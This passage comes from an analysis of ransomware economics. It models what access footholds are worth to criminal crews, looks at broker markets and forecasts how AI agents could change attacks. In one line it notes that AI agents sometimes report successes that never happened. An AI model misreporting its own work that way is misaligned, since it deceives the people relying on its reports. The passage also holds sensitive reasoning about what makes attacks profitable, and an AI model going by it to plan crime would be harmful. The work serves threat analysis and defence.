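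Even at $439, buying footholds would be risky, because only 5.6% of them bring in any money. An affiliate who buys 20 spends about $49,000, including labour, and has a 32% chance of receiving nothing. A large group can absorb that loss, but a newcomer might have to stop.

The result also changes a great deal with each input.

| What changes | Expected income | Highest price for access |
|---|---|---|
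| Nothing | $2,668 | $668 |
| 10% of attacks succeed | $1,334 | – |
| 40% of attacks succeed | $5,336 | $3,336 |
| 15% of victims pay (Coveware, data theft only) | $1,429 | – |
| 19% of victims pay (Coveware, all clients) | $1,811 | – |
| Victims pay $150,000 (Coveware's median) | $6,720 | $4,720 |
| Victims pay $769,000 (Sophos's median) | $34,451 | $32,451 |
| The affiliate keeps 90% | $3,002 | $1,002 |
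| Labour costs $1,000 | $2,668 | $1,668 |
| Labour costs $3,000 | $2,668 | – |

*A dash means that the attack loses money even if access is free. Coveware's figures are for the second quarter of 2026.*

The 19% payment rate is the record low that Coveware reports for its own clients, and the $769,000 payment comes from Sophos's survey of victims. Neither group is typical of the companies whose access is ordinarily listed for sale, and combining one firm's payment rate with another's payment size can produce almost any estimate.

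Labour matters more than access in this example. If brokers gave footholds away, the affiliate would save $439 on each one, whereas AI that halved the labour would save $1,000. The $2,000 labour cost is an average over good and bad footholds, so much of the saving could come from giving up sooner on the bad ones. For example, if a failed attempt costs $500 in labour, a successful one costs $8,000, and one in five succeeds, the average is $2,000. An agent that recognised hopeless networks at once would cut that average to $1,600 without reducing the labour in successful attacks.

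### Why the median payment misleads

A crew's income over many attacks depends on the mean payment, which includes the rare large ransoms, so this calculation should use the mean rather than the median. Among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, the mean payment was more than 12 times the median.

Chainalysis doesn't publish a mean ransom payment, but its other figures allow an estimate. If 28% of about 8,000 claimed victims paid, they made about 2,240 payments. Dividing the $820 million in traced ransoms by that number gives a mean of about $366,000, six times the median. With this mean, the expected income from a foothold rises to $16,400, and a crew could pay up to $14,400 for access.

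A price as low as $439 is then hard to explain. Perhaps most footholds are much worse than assumed. With a mean payment of $366,000, a crew that pays $439 needs only 3% of its attacks to succeed to break even. Or crews may be so short of time that they turn down a foothold worth thousands of dollars because they have a better one waiting.

The mean is also flawed, because a few very large companies account for much of it, and nobody buys access to those for $439. The right figure would be the mean payment by companies whose access sells at that price, but no firm publishes it.

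### The victims that cheap access brings within reach

With the original inputs, an attacker who buys access at the 2023 price of $1,427 breaks even if the victim would pay about $76,500. The break-even payment drops to $54,400 if access sells for $439, and would be $44,600 if access were free. Cheaper access therefore makes a fairly narrow band of smaller victims worth attacking.

Companies with revenues under $50 million, which paid a median of $50,000 in Sophos's survey, are close to the break-even point for attackers. An attack on one of them brings in an expected $2,240, so after labour a crew could pay at most $240 for the foothold. It would lose money at a price of $439 but make a profit at $100. For a company with revenue above $5 billion, where the median payment was $5.7 million, the expected income is more than $255,000. The price of a foothold has fallen by $988 since 2023, which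 is 44% of the expected income from the smaller company and 0.4% of that from the larger one.

Small companies also tend to be easier to attack. According to Sophos, only one in three smaller organisations stopped the attack before criminals encrypted their data. If attacks on small companies succeeded 25% of the time instead of 20%, a crew could pay $800 for a foothold instead of $240.

Cheaper labour would make far more victims profitable to attack than cheaper access would. If AI cut the labour cost to $500 per foothold, an attack at today's access price would break even at a ransom payment of about $21,000.

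### When buyers can't judge quality

So far we have assumed that the buyer knows the odds, but in practice a buyer sees a short description written by an anonymous criminal. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio asked why criminals would sell stolen card numbers for a few dollars when each card might be worth thousands. They argued that the chat channels where these sales happened were a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which only sellers know the quality of the goods.

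Such a market can collapse even when every sale would benefit both sides. Suppose footholds are worth anything from $0 to $1,000 to their sellers, in equal numbers at every value, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $600, sellers offer only the footholds they value at $600 or less. Those are worth an average of $300 to sellers and $450 to buyers, so no informed buyer pays $600. If the price drops to $450, sellers withdraw the best of the remaining footholds, and buyers will pay only about $338. The same thing happens at every price down to zero.

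Fraud by sellers makes this worse. Herley and Florêncio describe "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing, as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a working card number yields $35 on average after banks block most of the fraud, and sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, that price makes sense only if 80% of the cards on offer come from rippers.

In the foothold example, if a third of listings were fake, the highest price would fall from $668 to about $445. Genuine but useless footholds lower the price more, because the crew works on them before giving up. If a quarter of purchases each took the full $2,000 of labour and then failed for reasons the buyer couldn't have foreseen, the highest price would fall to almost nothing. AI could easily produce both kinds in bulk, since agents sometimes report successes that never happened and can't always tell a company's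 internal network from a forgotten test server.

Criminals can avoid rippers by sticking with partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers, with organised gangs making most of the profit and everyone else trading in open markets full of rippers. ZeroFox describes a similar split among access brokers, with cheap access sold in bulk and administrator-level access sold privately through trusted relationships. A newcomer with a capable AI tool would start in the lower tier, where an oversupply would lower prices most.

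The comparison has limits. Anyone could join those chat channels by choosing a username, and none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio drew on recorded a completed sale. Brokers, by contrast, demonstrably get paid. A buyer can log in to check that a foothold works, but can't so easily check whether anyone else has bought it.

### One network, several buyers

A crew needs a foothold to itself, but a broker can sell the same one more than once. If two crews buy the same foothold and each has an even chance of getting there first, each expects to earn $1,334, which doesn't cover its labour. A buyer who suspects this will offer less or not buy at all. Because two sales can involve the same network, sales can double without any increase in the number of companies at risk.

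Victims can also become less willing to pay when several criminals hold the same data. After the break-in at Klue, the market intelligence service, someone reportedly paid the Icarus group to delete the stolen data. Coveware says a separate group then turned out to have kept the victims' names and samples of the data. It adds that thieves often steal the same customer data more than once in a year, and that going through this once is enough to show a company how little a payment achieves.

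A flood of footholds could have the same effect on a larger scale. Each crew gains by attacking, but victims learn from repeat attacks that paying doesn't end the problem, and all crews lose money as a result. In the example, if the payment rate fell from 28% to 21%, expected income would only just cover labour, even if access were free.

### Choosing better targets

The model also treats every foothold as equally valuable, so it understates the harm from a surplus of unused footholds. Suppose nine in ten footholds are worth $2,000 each to a crew and one in ten is worth $20,000. A crew with ten footholds and time to use them all earns $38,000. With a hundred footholds and still only time for ten attacks, it could earn $200,000 by attacking the ten companies that can pay most.

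This works only if the crew can tell which footholds are valuable. A company's revenue is easy to look up, but the state of its backups and the sensitivity of its files usually aren't visible from outside. AI could help by briefly checking each network before anyone in the crew spends time on it.

### Newcomers and crews that don't buy

Capacity isn't fixed either, because profits attract new attackers. One-person and small-group operations, which Coveware calls lone wolves, grew from 13% of its cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second. An attacker who keeps the whole ransom can afford to pay $1,335 for access, twice the $668 that the affiliate in the example can afford. The increase in lone wolves is consistent with AI lowering the barrier to entry, but some may be experienced affiliates who left a group, and Coveware finds lone wolves especially hard to identify.

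Newcomers may attack even when the average attack loses money. Herley and Florêncio compare online crime to the Klondike gold rush, in which more than 100,000 prospectors set out and fewer than 4,000 found gold. The prospectors spent about $1,000 each, or some $100 million in total, to extract gold worth $50 million. Herley and Florêncio think exaggerated estimates of criminal profits attract recruits in the same way. A flood of cheap footholds and stories about AI agents could produce a wave of attacks that lose money but still do serious damage to victims.

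Other attackers may not need to buy footholds. A crew whose own agents can find a suitable one for $80 has no reason to pay a broker $439, so the cost of finding footholds in-house would limit what brokers can charge. If many crews found their own, attacks could rise while listings, prices and brokers' income all fell.

Intruders can also keep their footholds and find a partner to help exploit them. Unit 42 describes a group it calls TGR-CRI-1135, which has worked with ransomware and extortion operators to make money from its own break-ins. One of those operators, Lapsus$, posted stolen data on its leak site in May 2026. A partnership like this adds both a foothold and the labour to exploit it, and may never involve a sale.

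### Will brokers lose their business?

Bob McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, expects AI to make basic access less valuable. He told a Dublin conference in November 2026 that tools like ARTEX let attackers find and exploit weaknesses so quickly that any vulnerable or misconfigured system on the internet "will be compromised" (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). He thinks brokers will respond by selling higher privileges to ransomware groups.

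The buyer's calculation supports that strategy, at least at first. Suppose a crew normally spends $1,200 of its $2,000 in labour on gaining administrator rights, and starting with those rights raises its success rate from 20% to 40%. It could then pay up to $4,536 for an administrator foothold, almost seven times its limit for an ordinary one.

But AI could erode that premium too. If the crew's own agent could upgrade an ordinary foothold to administrator access for $100, and the attacks that followed succeeded just as often, the crew would pay only $100 more for a foothold that a broker had already upgraded. Aurora's agents have done this kind of work in real networks, though many of their commands failed. McArdle's forecast is therefore most likely to hold if AI gets good at breaking in well before it gets good at taking over networks. He also expects agents to speed up everything after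 the break-in, which would leave brokers only a short time to profit from the change.

McArdle also predicts more ransomware groups in 2027, followed by "hostile takeovers" in which large groups absorb small ones for their technology or their affiliates. Takeovers for affiliates would mean that skilled people are still scarce. He also expects thieves to sell more data, because AI can sort it into valuable collections. That would raise the income from attacks on victims who refuse to pay.

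ZeroFox expects brokers to remain essential in 2027 and to become harder to observe. It also expects them to automate the checking and listing of footholds, and so sell them sooner. Its forecast is compatible with McArdle's if brokers sell more footholds at lower prices, or earn more of their income from administrator access. The forecasts would conflict if crews stopped buying from brokers. In its earlier analysis, ZeroFox judged that the market was becoming more selective rather than larger.

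ZeroFox also expects a premium for access to vendors that hold credentials for their customers. The size of the premium depends on how many victims the buyer can handle. If a vendor has 200 customers, a crew that encrypts networks and has time for ten victims would pay for the ten best. A data thief with a script might reach all 200. If copying each customer's data took $100 of labour and the other inputs stayed the same, each customer would be worth about $1,330 to the thief even at a payment rate of 15%, or $266,000 in total. That estimate is probably too high, because the vendor can cancel all the tokens at once and companies are tiring of this kind of extortion.

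ZeroFox forecasts at least 2,000 ransomware incidents overall in the first quarter of 2027. It expects few victims to pay, but it expects those who do to pay more. TrendAI and ZeroFox both sell protection against these threats, and neither states a method for its forecast that an outsider could check.

### Two British forecasts, two years on

Britain's NCSC published a forecast in January 2024 that can be compared with events. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that better access through AI would "likely" add to the global ransomware threat over the next two years. It expected AI to help low-skilled criminals a great deal with phishing and other deception, but not at all with moving through a network after the break-in. It expected organised crime groups to improve minimally at that later work. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the change "evolutionary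 not revolutionary", according to the security company Malwarebytes.

Ransomware attacks increased over those two years, and AI made personalised phishing much cheaper. But nobody has shown how much of the increase came from AI-assisted access.

The judgement about low-skilled criminals held for almost all of the two years. In January 2026, as that period was ending, the low-skilled FortiGate attacker began using AI for advice on moving through victims' networks, with some success. By the summer, Aurora's operators were giving that work to AI agents.

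In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC shifted its emphasis from deception to software flaws. It said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on unpatched systems, and would further shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation. VulnCheck's counts for the first half of 2026 don't clearly show this yet.

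In the same assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. JADEPUFFER comes closest to contradicting this, but it broke in through a known flaw, which hardly counts as an advanced attack. The NCSC also expected skilled criminals to offer AI tools as a service, which would help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. ARTEX went beyond that forecast, because the original was free and its users broke into banks and government bodies, though the NCSC had warned that technical surprises were likely.

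### Three outcomes and how to recognise them

A large increase in footholds could produce an idle glut, more attacks on small companies, or growth at every stage from break-in to payment.

| | Idle glut | More small victims | Growth at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of basic access | Falls towards brokers' costs | Falls | May hold steady |
| Attacks | Little change | Rise, mostly on small companies | Rise at all sizes |
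| Total ransoms | Flat, or higher if crews choose richer victims | Rise less than attacks | Rise about as fast as attacks |
| Extra price for administrator access | Stays high | Narrows for small networks | Narrows everywhere |

In an idle glut, brokers offer more footholds than crews can use, and many go unsold. Crews would still need skilled people, so groups would probably keep offering affiliates generous shares. Crews would probably also keep paying extra for administrator access, because it saves labour. Large companies could still face more danger, because crews would have more of them to choose from.

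Crews would attack more small companies only if both labour and access became cheaper. Suppose AI cuts labour to $500 per foothold and access costs $100. Crews carry out their usual 1,000 attacks and add 1,000 on companies where each ransom would be only $30,000. If the success and payment rates stay the same, attacks double but total ransoms rise by only half. The number of groups would probably grow too, since attacking small companies would take less skill.

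In 2025, claimed victims rose but ransoms did not, which somewhat resembles this outcome. Victim size fits less well. The median victim among Coveware's clients had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than in the previous quarter. But that figure may leave out very small companies, because they are less likely to hire a firm like Coveware.

For every stage of the ransomware business to grow, AI would have to expand crews' capacity to monetize footholds as well as the supply of footholds. If both grew tenfold and victims paid as before, attacks and ransoms would also grow tenfold. The price of a foothold might barely change despite the larger supply, because crews would want ten times as many. A stable price with rapidly growing sales would therefore be a worse sign for victims than a falling price.

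The gap between the price of administrator access and the average price would be more informative. If agents could reliably take over networks, the gap should shrink, because crews would have little reason to pay so much more for administrator access. A shrinking gap and rising ransoms together would be strong evidence that AI had relieved the shortage of labour.

Growth could also come in a single burst. Coveware thinks models as capable as Mythos Preview have made a systemic extortion event much more likely, and points to WannaCry, the 2017 attack that spread around the world within days. Such an attack would need little work in each network. Its victims would appear on leak sites or in the news almost at once, but a modest rise in ransoms might not show up until long afterwards, because Chainalysis keeps finding payments after it first publishes a year's total.
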